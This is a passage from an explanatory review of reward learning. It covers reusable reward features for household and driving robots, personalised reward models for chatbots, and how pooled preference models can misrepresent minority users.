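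Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a known one. Suppose the robot has learned only the first two routes, and user C has weights (−1, −3, −3). The returns are −13 past the laptop and −10 past the person, so the robot can immediately choose the second. But the detour, which it has not learned, would have earned −9. A common technique, generalised policy improvement, takes the action in each state with the highest value under any known policy. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the resulting policy is at least as good as every known policy. However, *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that successor features do not directly give an optimal policy for an arbitrary new reward.

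### Learning features through practice

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, combined successor features with IRL in a method called BASIS. An agent first practises several tasks in one environment by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a known reward for each task. It learns a common φ, a common ψ and separate weights θₖ for each task k. Training reduces three errors:

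- the difference between φ·θₖ and the reward that the agent receives;
- the difference between ψ·θₖ, the value of an action, and the reward plus the discounted value of what follows;
- the difference between ψ(s, a) and φ(s, a) + γψ(s′, a′), which makes ψ a running total of φ.

The agent then sees demonstrations of a new task without rewards. It starts from the average of the weights from practice and adjusts θ and ψ to make the demonstrated actions probable under the maximum-entropy model. The features φ stay fixed, and the inferred reward is φ·θ. The agent has to adjust ψ because the feature totals depend on behaviour, and the demonstrator may behave unlike any policy from practice. It also keeps reducing the third error, because otherwise ψ·θ could match the demonstrator's actions while φ·θ was unrelated to them.

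Practice tasks require a simulator but no demonstrations, which is an advantage over methods that learn features from earlier IRL problems. But someone has to write the rewards for these tasks, and Abdulhai and colleagues identify the need for relevant tasks as the method's main limitation.

### Gridworld, highway and roundabout tests

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS with simulated demonstrators in three environments. In Fruit-Picking, a gridworld, each practice task rewarded one colour of fruit, and the new demonstrator collected 80% red fruit, 20% orange and no green. In the highway and roundabout environments, rewards depended on speed, distance to other cars and collisions. The highway rewards also depended on the lane. The new demonstrator had a combination of preferences that had not appeared in the practice tasks, such as driving at 28 metres per second while staying a distance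 of 10 from the car in front.

The study compared BASIS with three baselines. IQ-Learn is an imitation method that learns action values, and IQL (inverse Q-learning) is a deep IRL method. The third used the same network as BASIS but learned from demonstrations of earlier tasks instead of from practice. BASIS came closest to the demonstrator's return in all three environments, and it surpassed the baselines' final results with less than a third of the demonstrations. On the highway, it kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn. The other two baselines showed almost no lane preference.

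In Fruit-Picking, the policy BASIS learned from 10,000 demonstrations still earned a return of only 25, compared with the demonstrator's 40. BASIS needed far fewer demonstrations to estimate the reward, and its estimate after 100 was better than the baselines' estimates after 1,000.

Some of BASIS's advantage came from how it represents rewards and values rather than from reuse. A version without any practice still matched or beat all three baselines in Fruit-Picking and on the highway, though it did poorly in the roundabout, the most complex environment. The full method did best in every environment, which is good evidence that practice helped too.

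The tests also made it fairly easy to express new rewards with old features. A preference for 80% red and 20% orange fruit is close to a weighted sum of the practised rewards. The driving tests are harder, since a preference for one speed is not necessarily a weighted sum of preferences for other speeds. Abdulhai and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the practice tasks. When they let φ change during IRL on the highway, the results hardly changed. This suggests that the features were already sufficient there, but not that they would be sufficient for a driver who cared about something like a passenger's comfort. The network had 64 features, but Fruit-Picking had only three practice tasks, so the known rewards constrained only three weighted sums of those features.

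### Teaching one feature at a time

People can also teach a robot features directly. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), they do this by giving "feature traces". To teach closeness to a laptop, a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along every trace. Training treats each pair of states in a trace as a Bradley-Terry comparison in which the earlier state should have the higher value. The network also learns to give all the starting points one value and all the end points another.

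A trace contains a lot of information. The average trace in these experiments has 31 states, which yield 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces yield 4,650. A trace deals with only one feature, whereas a demonstration of the whole task has to show both what matters and how much. A trace also includes bad states that a competent demonstrator would avoid.

Bobu and colleagues first taught a robot arm six features themselves. Four traces were enough for height above the table or closeness to a laptop, but a feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more. They then asked 12 people, all with a technical background, to teach three features in a simulator with ten traces each. The resulting features had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of random ones. However, the researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the participants did not have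 to work out what they cared about.

The next tests examined whether taught features lead to better rewards. In one set, the robot already had two features, and the reward also depended on a third. The robot learned the third feature from traces and the weights from corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. This method was compared with a deep version of maximum-entropy IRL, which learned from demonstrations using a network with about 20,000 parameters. The robot with the taught feature recovered the reward more accurately, even when novices had taught the feature in the simulator and the comparison method had expert demonstrations on the physical robot. Since an expert supplied the corrections, this test also showed that a reward taught by one person can use a feature taught by another.

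Building the whole reward from taught features worked less reliably. With expert-taught features, the method still beat deep IRL overall, most of all for rewards with two or three features. With features taught by novices, it had no reliable advantage. Each feature adds errors, and Bobu and colleagues also blame the simulator, where participants had to demonstrate 3D movements with a mouse. The comparison favoured deep IRL in the same way as before. Novices may do better with a real arm, but no experiment here tested that.

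### Features whose importance depends on context

A fixed weight on closeness to the stove cannot be right both when the stove is hot and when it is off. A robot could learn a separate reward for each temperature, but the person's concern for safety has not changed. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, put the context into the feature instead. For example, with

r(s) = θ × heat × closeness to the stove

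the same negative θ gives a strong penalty near a hot stove and none near a cold one. Their "calibrated features" are neural networks that take the ordinary feature and the full state, and work out which parts of the state should change the feature. To train one, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which of them it respects, say, the distance to the stove better. The answer does not depend on how much the person values safety compared with speed, so the robot can reuse the calibrated feature in many rewards.

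In simulated tests, an arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil near a stove, a laptop or a person. The baseline learned a common representation from preferences on up to 50 training tasks. The calibrated features and the baseline received the same number of questions in advance, and then had to learn ten new rewards from a few comparisons each. The largest gain was 14.91 percentage points, in a case where the calibrated features ranked 80.2% of test pairs correctly after five comparisons and the best baseline ranked 65.3%. After five or ten comparisons, gains ranged from about 5 to 15 points when one feature depended on context, and from 4 to 10 points when all three did.

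Freezing the calibrated features while learning a new reward gave the best results, especially with few comparisons. With three frozen features, five comparisons only have to determine three weights. Freezing the baseline's features made little difference at first, but with more data the baseline did better when its features could change. This comparison is a useful test of any set of features, because if training them further keeps improving the reward, the frozen features were probably missing something.

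The simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, the form the method assumes. The method also started from sensible features, such as distance to the stove. In the tests with one context-dependent feature, the learner was given that feature's identity.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach two calibrated features in person, with 100 questions per feature. Participants rated how well the feature matched their preference on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating rose from 12.3 for the ordinary feature to 19.4 after 25 answers and 22.3 after 50, then levelled off. This experiment tested whether people can teach such features, not whether the robot needs fewer comparisons when it later uses them to learn a reward.

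The participants disagreed about the shape of the feature, which makes it harder to share. Seven of the 12 broadly wanted the robot to stay further from the stove the hotter it was. One wanted the same distance whatever the temperature, and another made an exception if the robot was holding a spatula. Giving each person their own weight on the majority's feature would not be enough. Someone who wants the robot to avoid a cold stove needs a penalty there, but the majority's feature has none, and changing its weight cannot add one.

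### One encoder for many users

These methods all learn features with some help from rewards or from answers about a particular feature. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREC, a method that learns features from recorded movement alone. PREC pools all users' trajectories to train an encoder, a network that turns a state and an action into a list of features. The encoder learns to predict how the state will change in the next step. This training uses no preference labels, so mistaken labels cannot distort the encoder.

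PREC then freezes the encoder and fits several reward decoders, networks that turn the features into a reward. The data are short trajectories that users have labelled good or bad. PREC repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the decoder that best explains their labels.
2. It retrains each decoder on the users assigned to it, with a small weight on everyone else's labels so that a decoder with few users does not overfit.

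Finally, each decoder trains one policy, so all users in a cluster share a reward and have no individual weights. Kim and colleagues chose this partly because some robots, such as medical exoskeletons, need safety validation, and validating a separate policy for every user would be impractical.

Researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking or running robots. Thirty scripted users each labelled 50 or 100 trajectories and differed in how they weighed three qualities, such as posture, energy use and regular gait. With three or five clusters and no errors in the labels, PREC gave users higher average scores than a single reward for everyone, separate rewards, or rewards based on a learned code for each user. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

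To see how much the encoder contributed, they replaced it with an ordinary network without that pre-training. The table shows how well the final policies satisfied the users, from 0 to 1.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, pre-trained encoder | 0.798 | 0.468 | 0.766 | 0.577 |
| All users, ordinary network | 0.784 | 0.417 | 0.643 | 0.512 |
| Worst-off 30%, pre-trained encoder | 0.574 | 0.165 | 0.585 | 0.481 |
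| Worst-off 30%, ordinary network | 0.545 | 0.141 | 0.510 | 0.425 |

The encoder helped in every environment, including for the users whom the policies served worst. However, these users valued only aspects of movement, which an encoder trained to predict movement is likely to capture. This training would not encourage it to represent the noise a robot makes if noise does not affect the next step. Real users, whom Kim and colleagues plan to study next, may well care about things like noise.

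### When the features leave something out

Suitable features always exist for a single reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* notes that the reward itself can serve as the only feature, with a weight of 1. Assuming that the features are suitable becomes risky when the robot reuses them for someone new.

Suppose user D wants the robot to carry the coffee low over the table, but none of the robot's three features measures height. If two routes have the same totals for tilt, laptop and person, the robot predicts that D is indifferent between them, whatever the weights. As with a basis that is too small, more data cannot remove this error. A personal term doesn't help either, because it can only weight features the robot has.

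The robot may also learn the wrong preference. If the low routes in D's demonstrations happened to stay farther from the laptop, the robot will infer that D wants to avoid the laptop. It will behave well until someone moves the laptop, and then it will steer around the laptop while carrying the cup too high.

A driving study suggests that hand-written reward features often leave out things that matter to drivers. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 licensed drivers to compare pairs of simulated trajectories and pick the one they preferred. The reward had four hand-written features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. A neural network then learned one more feature from each driver's answers. Adding it improved predictions of new choices by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was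 the driver whose choices the original four features already predicted best.

The original features did not necessarily leave out a whole aspect of driving, though, since the network's inputs (position, heading, speed and distance to the other car) were much the same quantities that the hand-written features used. For one driver, the learned feature peaked sharply when the car was pointing straight down the road, which the heading feature already rewarded. So a feature can measure the right quantity but have the wrong shape for a particular person. Each driver also answered 100 questions to train and select the learned feature, which is a large part of the effort that reusing features should save.

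### Detecting and adding a feature

Bobu and colleagues' robot can notice that a feature is missing when someone corrects it. It compares the person's push, a, with the smallest push, a\*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence that the known features explain the push is proportional to

1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a\*‖²)

Suppose the push has a squared size of 9. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 8, the difference is 1. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of only 1, the difference is 8 and the confidence is an eighth as high, because most of the push did something that the features do not measure. When the confidence is below a set threshold, the robot asks for traces of a new feature, adds the feature with a weight of zero, and then uses the original push to update the weight.

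A clumsy push could make the robot ask about a missing feature when none is missing. The opposite error is harder to notice. If moving the cup lower also moves it away from the laptop, the known features may explain D's push well, and the robot will not ask about height.

A robot may also have a feature but learn nothing about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model a demonstrator who pays a different amount of attention βᵢ to each feature:

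P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁f₁ + β₂θ₂f₂ + …)

where fᵢ is the trajectory's total for feature i. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour, so someone who cares about the laptop but was busy keeping the cup upright looks the same as someone who doesn't care about it. Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. It then says, for instance, that it is unsure about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and with people teaching a real arm, such requests recovered rewards better than random requests or simply collecting more demonstrations.

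*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which comparisons to ask about. Both methods assume a list of candidate features, so they cannot find a feature that is missing from it. Merker and colleagues also use a language model to judge which features are likely to matter in a task. This avoids pointless questions, but it makes the robot less likely to ask about an unusual preference, even when the list includes the right feature.

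Even when a person moves the robot to teach it a new feature, their meaning may be unclear. If a cup stands beside the laptop, a trace that leads away from one also leads away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person move the objects while the robot repeats the same motion. If the motion becomes acceptable once the laptop has moved, the laptop must have been the problem. In a simulated test, none of the models could separate the laptop from the cup using traces in which the robot moved. With traces in which the laptop moved, a model that measured the robot's position relative to each object learned a feature close to the true one, while two more flexible models learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers provided all the traces themselves and have not yet studied how other people would choose between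 moving the robot and moving the objects.

When a robot learns a new feature, it could set that feature's weight to zero for all existing users, which would leave their rewards unchanged. If it had kept their demonstrations, it could also refit their weights, which might show that some of them had wanted the cup low all along. Refitting would be backward transfer, but none of these studies tried it.

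## Language-model preference data: one basis, different weights for each user

Companies usually train chatbots with a single reward model fit to many people's choices between answers. This is complete pooling, and it cannot satisfy everyone when users disagree. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A chatbot that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users, and one that alternates disappoints everyone about half the time. Four methods from 2025 share part of the reward model across users and fit the rest to each user, much as a robot can reuse its reward features and learn new weights.

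### From demonstrations to comparisons

These methods infer rewards from choices between two answers instead of from demonstrations. Under the maximum-entropy model, a demonstrator who could produce only two trajectories would choose between them with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a comparison is like a demonstration with one step and two possible actions. The earlier results on sharing a linear reward therefore apply here too, including the remixing ambiguity and the lasting error from a basis that is too small.

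The two problems differ in planning. A chatbot's whole answer counts as one action, so the learner needs no model of the environment and does not have to work out a new policy each time the reward changes. Potential shaping only adds the same amount to the reward of both answers, and that amount depends only on the prompt. The learner cannot recover this amount from comparisons, but the chatbot does not need it because it never chooses the prompt. For the same reason, success with chatbots is weak evidence that a reward learned in one environment will work in another with different dynamics.

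### Two scores and two users

In the basic model, a network turns a prompt x and an answer y into K scores, φ(x, y). User i has one weight for each score:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ·φ(x, y)

The scores are the reward basis, and the weights are the user's coefficients. The Bradley-Terry formula, with β = 1, converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the user chooses each one.

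Suppose the two scores measure detail and friendliness, and someone asks how to get a wine stain out of a carpet. User A has weights (0.8, 0.2) and user B has weights (0.2, 0.8).

| Answer | Detail | Friendliness | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A chooses answer 1 about 80% of the time, and B chooses answer 2 about 60% of the time. A common reward with the average weights (0.5, 0.5) ranks answer 1 higher for both. Even with B's exact weights, a learner could predict only about 60% of B's choices between these two answers. The maximum accuracy on real people is therefore below 100%, and researchers rarely know what it is.

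Learning has two phases. In the first, the learner trains the network together with the weights of many "seen" users to make their recorded choices as probable as possible. In the second, it freezes the network and fits only the weights of a new, "unseen" user to a few of their comparisons, which is an ordinary logistic regression. The procedure allows forward transfer but no backward transfer, since the new user's data cannot improve anyone else's reward while the network is frozen.

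### LoRe and the limits of its weights

The simplest version is low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025). It starts from an existing reward model, trained by other researchers on general preferences, that converts each prompt and answer into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. LoRe then learns a matrix that turns the embedding into K scores. The factorisation is the same as in ELIRL, with the embedding in place of hand-written features. Bose and colleagues choose K between 2 and 50 by testing predictions on held-out data. With five scores and 643 users, LoRe has to fit about 24,000 numbers. Variational preference learning (VPL), an earlier method in which a network turns a user's comparisons into a code that the reward model takes as input, has about 2.4 million.

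LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so everyone's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards. With only one basis reward, every user gets the same reward. Because no weight can be negative, a higher score on a basis reward cannot count against an answer for any user. Suppose a third answer about the wine stain scores 3 for detail and 2 for friendliness. It is as detailed as answer 1 and friendlier, so LoRe cannot represent anyone who prefers answer 1, such as a person who finds chatty answers irritating. A basis reward for unfriendliness would solve the problem, but training is unlikely to produce one unless enough seen users need it.

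The rule also fixes the strength of each person's preferences. Someone with weights of (1.6, 0.4) ranks all answers as user A does, but chooses answer 1 about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for user A. These weights sum to two, so LoRe cannot use them with the same two scores. The rule therefore affects the probabilities LoRe predicts, but not which answer it picks.

With three basis rewards, every user's reward must lie inside a triangle whose corners are those rewards. Training can move the corners outward to enclose all the users seen in training. If a new user lies outside the triangle, LoRe gives them a reward on its edge, and further comparisons will not move that reward beyond the edge. But the rule against negative weights also makes the basis less ambiguous, because many ways of remixing it would give some user a negative weight. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which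 models a jury of users with a similar basis, relaxes the rule, letting some people put negative weight on what others value.

### Three other ways to share

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that allows weights of either sign and trains a language model with half a billion parameters to produce the scores. Training the network and the weights together is unstable because the reward depends only on their product. PReF therefore starts with a table of choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition finds the K patterns that best reproduce the table, which gives initial weights and scores. PReF fits the network to these scores, then adjusts both the network and the weights to make the choices more probable while penalising large weights. Without the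 initial decomposition, results varied much more from run to run.

The table is informative only if many people judge the same pairs, which is rare in data sets of real choices. Shenfeld and colleagues used eight scores in one data set and six in another. With 40 answers from each new user, using more than six scores helped little. The table's singular values also levelled off at about six, so the researchers suggest looking for this point when choosing K.

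PReF is the only one of the four methods that chooses its questions. It keeps a running total of what earlier answers have revealed,

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

where d is the difference in scores between the two answers in an earlier question, p is the predicted probability of the user's choice, and β is the strength of the penalty on the weights. The next question is the one with the largest value of dᵀH⁻¹d. Suppose that in eight earlier questions the answers differed by one unit of detail and not at all in friendliness, and that each was a toss-up. With β = 0.5, the entries of H are 2.5 for detail and 0.5 for friendliness. Another question about detail has a value of 1/2.5 = 0.4, and one about friendliness has a value of 1/0.5 = 2, so PReF asks about friendliness. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. But PReF has no way to look for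 a preference that none of its scores measures.

In their reward-feature model, Barreto and colleagues replace the final layer of a language model with K outputs and train the whole network together with unrestricted user weights. New users answer randomly chosen questions. Most tests used 32 features, and with 32 or more the model stayed accurate even when users disagreed strongly.

One of their comparisons shows why the learner should know who made each choice. They trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices without user labels, then refitted its last layer to each new user. The refitted models did no better than the original, presumably because its features captured what people agreed on and too little of how they differed.

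In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) share parameters inside the network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to adjust a large model cheaply. It leaves each big matrix of the model unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. In Liu and colleagues' version, user i gets

Θᵢ = Θ_init + B Wᵢ

where everybody has the same B and each user has their own Wᵢ. If the big matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin ones have rank 32, Wᵢ contains 131,072 numbers. It can express far more than a short list of weights, but a few comparisons cannot determine it.

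| | What users share | Personal part | Questions for a new user | Number of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | a matrix applied to fixed embeddings | non-negative weights that sum to one | whichever comparisons exist | 2 to 50, by cross-validation |
| PReF | a trained network | weights of either sign, with a penalty | the most uncertain ones | 6 or 8 |
| Reward-feature model | a trained network | weights of either sign | random | 32 in most tests |
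| Shared LoRA | one of the two thin matrices | the other thin matrix | no new users tested | rank 32 |

### What the guarantees cover

Barreto and colleagues proved a bound that helps with planning data collection. Suppose m randomly chosen people each judge n random pairs. For any one fixed model, the average loss on these data differs from the average loss over the whole population by at most

[g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))] / 3m

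with probability 1 − δ. Here g is ln(2/δ), and the loss lies between 0 and 1. V₁ is how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and V₂ is how much people's average losses differ.

With V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.047 for 100 people who make ten comparisons each. Asking each of them for a thousand comparisons lowers it only to 0.042, because the sample still contains only 100 people. Spreading the original thousand comparisons over a thousand people lowers it to 0.020. This is a reason to recruit more people, but one comparison per person is too little to fit anyone's weights. The result requires the raters to be a random sample of future users, which paid annotators usually are not.

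Liu and colleagues derived how the data required from each user grows with the size of the model. For a matrix with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, rank k and N users, the requirement is proportional to

k(d₁/N + d₂)

apart from logarithmic factors. For d₁ = d₂ = 4,096 and k = 32, this is about 157,000 with five users. Adjusting the full matrix would give 16.8 million, and separate LoRA for each user 262,000. Most of the saving thus comes from using thin matrices at all. Sharing one of them can at best halve what remains, however many users there are.

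The proof assumes that rewards change smoothly with the parameters and that the data represent differences between rewards well enough. Each user's bound also contains the squared distance between their true parameters and the best approximation the shared matrix allows, a distance that more data does not reduce.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in PReF, a region around a user's estimated weights contains the true weights with high probability if the scores are correct and the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The region grows exponentially with the number of scores. It is more useful for justifying how PReF ranks questions than for measuring the error in a user's weights.

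### Accuracy with simulated users

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, a data set in which ten existing reward models score eight chatbots' answers to each of 10,402 prompts. They created each user by drawing random weights for the ten reward models. A thousand seen users supplied 45 comparisons each, and a thousand new users supplied nine.

The table gives the percentage of held-out choices each method predicted, first for seen users and then for unseen ones. PAL, a second earlier method, represents each user by an ideal answer and scores other answers by their distance from it. According to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that a bug in the released preprocessing affected LoRe's published accuracies, so LoRe's figures may be unreliable.

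| Seen / unseen | Very different users | More similar users |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 78.4 / 76.1 | 82.7 / 83.7 |
| One reward fitted to everyone | 86.3 / 86.4 | 93.2 / 93.1 |
| VPL | 86.4 / 86.5 | 92.0 / 92.8 |
| PAL | 85.0 / 86.5 | 91.7 / 91.8 |
| LoRe | 94.3 / 93.3 | 96.0 / 96.1 |

For new users, LoRe beats the common reward by 6.9 percentage points when users are very different and by 3.0 when they are more alike, as one would expect. But the simulated users' weights are non-negative and sum to one, exactly as LoRe assumes, so the test cannot measure how much worse LoRe predicts the choices of users who don't fit this assumption. Each comparison is also between a user's favourite and least favourite of the eight answers, and such choices are easier to predict than most.

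Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play 84 users, each with two traits such as a taste for formal or humorous answers. They report that PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85% after 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user. VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL scored between 56% and 61%. The paper describes these figures as ranking accuracy in the text but as win rates against the original model's answers in the caption. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to do equally well.

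The PReF experiments also used profiles from PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people in 75 countries. PRISM's participants did not all judge the same answers, so GPT-4o simulated their choices, with 50 simulated people judging each pair. PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five responses and 80.2% after ten. Putting the participants' own written instructions into the prompt won 61.9% of the time. This comparison matters because *PRISM-X* (2026) describes instructions and stored memories in the prompt as the main way that deployed chatbots personalise their answers. However, GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the answers, and people may be less consistent than a model simulating them.

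Barreto and colleagues avoided role-play by defining users with formulas. They measured 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each property. After ten comparisons, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 new users. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which received the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both are 2024 models, and few people would have such arbitrary combinations of tastes, so the test is weak evidence of how well a current chatbot could infer a real user's preferences.

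A further test used existing reward models in place of users. Each had been trained on many real people's preferences, so it represented a group average. The researchers removed pairs on which nearly all the models agreed. They then trained the features on all but one of the models and used 50 comparisons to adapt to the remaining model. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat a common reward. Removing near-unanimous pairs makes the benefit look larger than it would be in ordinary use.

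### Accuracy with real users

Much less evidence comes from real people's choices. Bose and colleagues used two data sets. In TL;DR, paid annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers learned the basis from 20 of the 40 annotators who had made enough choices and tested it on the other 20, with 50 comparisons from each. From PRISM they took 643 seen and 643 unseen users, who averaged fewer than four training comparisons each.

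| Seen / unseen | TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 56.3 / 57.3 | 56.3 / 57.3 | 58.8 / 57.3 |
| One reward fitted to everyone | 60.0 / 60.0 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 64.0 / 61.0 |
| VPL | 63.6 / 62.1 | 63.4 / 62.7 | 64.6 / 58.2 |
| PAL | 64.1 / 64.9 | 64.4 / 63.8 | 70.8 / 59.0 |
| LoRe | 65.0 / 66.2 | 66.2 / 66.7 | 71.0 / 71.0 |

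For new users on TL;DR, LoRe's lead over the common reward fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each seen user supplied 50 more comparisons. The extra data helped the common reward much more than it helped LoRe. Some of LoRe's original advantage may therefore have come from handling scarce data better rather than from personal weights.

The PRISM result is hard to believe even without the known bug. It implies that about four comparisons raised accuracy for new users by ten points over a common reward, while PAL, which did equally well on seen users, lost two points. With only four noisy choices, the estimate for a new user should still depend mostly on the group average, as in the earlier calculation for household robots.

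Liu and colleagues also used TL;DR, but only comparisons from its five most active annotators, with 5,373 for training and 1,238 held out for each. Using Llama-3 8B, shared LoRA predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. Using the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, given about 6,200 held-out comparisons, so the second gain in particular is modest. Changing the underlying model made a far larger difference than sharing. The test included only annotators who had contributed to training, and few chatbot users will ever supply five thousand comparisons.

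The most direct evidence on whether people like the resulting answers is PReF's study with volunteers, who preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The abstract mentions this figure alongside the claim that PReF needs only ten responses, but each volunteer in the study first made 15 comparisons. They then judged another 15 pairs without knowing that the purpose had changed. The main text gives the number of volunteers as 28 and the appendix as 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a focus on science and technology.

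The basis in this study came entirely from the simulated users with two traits. It is encouraging that it helped real people, since such traits describe anyone's taste only crudely. However, GPT-4o wrote the default answer once, whereas the personalised answer was the best match from a large pool of revisions, so some of the 67% may reflect a general preference for revised answers. The study would have needed a third answer, chosen from the same pool with average weights, to isolate the effect of personal weights.

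### Do personal weights beat one common reward?

*Reward Basis Decomposition* (2026) tested LoRe more strictly, rerunning it with corrected preprocessing on 200 users of Community Alignment, a large collection of preferences from five countries. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of held-out ones, less than the original reward model's 64% without further training. A version that penalized large rewards reached 67% on held-out choices.

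None of that improvement came from personal weights. Removing each user's personal term and keeping only the common reward changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights never beat using the common reward, and with five comparisons it was 1.2 points less accurate. Personal weights had no reliable benefit on PRISM either. The common reward did transfer, beating the original reward model by 2.9 points on the new Community Alignment users. Learning from many people therefore helped new users through complete pooling, in which everyone shares one reward.

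Other researchers report a benefit from personalisation when the learner handles scarce data more carefully. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) criticise methods like LoRe for estimating each new user's weights in isolation. Their method, VRF, turns every comparison into an uncertain estimate of the user's tastes and averages the estimates, weighting each by its precision. For instance, if one comparison suggests a value of 1 with variance 1 and another a value of 3 with variance 4, the combined value is 1.4 with variance 0.8. VRF then compares the resulting distribution with the distributions for a set of common preference styles and gives more weight to the closer styles. A penalty keeps users near the mixture of these styles, so VRF comes closer to a hierarchical prior than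 LoRe does.

Lee and colleagues found that VRF beat a common reward, VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM, for both seen and unseen users. This does not necessarily contradict the null result, because VRF differs from the common reward in its training loss as well as its personal weights, and either could explain the improvement. *Reward Basis Decomposition* isolates the effect of the weights better by removing the personal part from an already trained model. But it tested only one way of fitting the weights, and a better way might reveal differences that it missed.

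Comparisons between personalised methods are often confounded too. *PerSPL* (2026) uses the same reward architecture for its own method as for LoRe, so those two are comparable. But it runs VPL and PAL on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, which are small, old language models, while most of the other methods use embeddings from a much stronger reward model. Any gap between the two groups could come from the language model. The field also depends heavily on a few data sets. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents another method for adapting to new users, again uses PRISM and 40 TL;DR annotators, so a good result on half of those annotators is evidence from only 20 people.

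Newer benchmarks suggest there is more to learn about individual users. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best general model, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area, although near-perfect accuracy was possible with the right information about the user. Comparisons may not be the best source of that information. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a ranking model that used a profile of the user but no preference labels. With a similar number of parameters, it beat PAL, PReF and LoRe on every data set in XRec, a group in which the same users recur. The test scored how closely the wording of the chosen text matched a reference, so it may have rewarded familiarity with a user's subjects and vocabulary more than knowledge of their preferences.

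## Results for users who differ from the majority

In most tests on real chatbot users, adding personal weights to a common reward did little to improve average accuracy. But an average can hide the results for a small group with different preferences, and complete pooling is most likely to misrepresent that group.

### How one reward combines conflicting choices

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied ordinary reward models trained on choices that depend on something missing from the model's input, such as who made the choice. They proved that the usual Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory, if there are unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers and the model can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer.

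One example is a chatbot that advises on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these make up 80% of users, and everyone always chooses the answer they value more.

| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
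| Essay advice | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Interview advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The grant has the highest average value but the lowest Borda count, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the grant were worth 1,000 to low-income students instead of 10, they would make the same choices, so the ranking would not change. Allowing for Bradley-Terry errors would hardly help, because someone who values the grant at 10 already picks it over essay advice 99.99% of the time.

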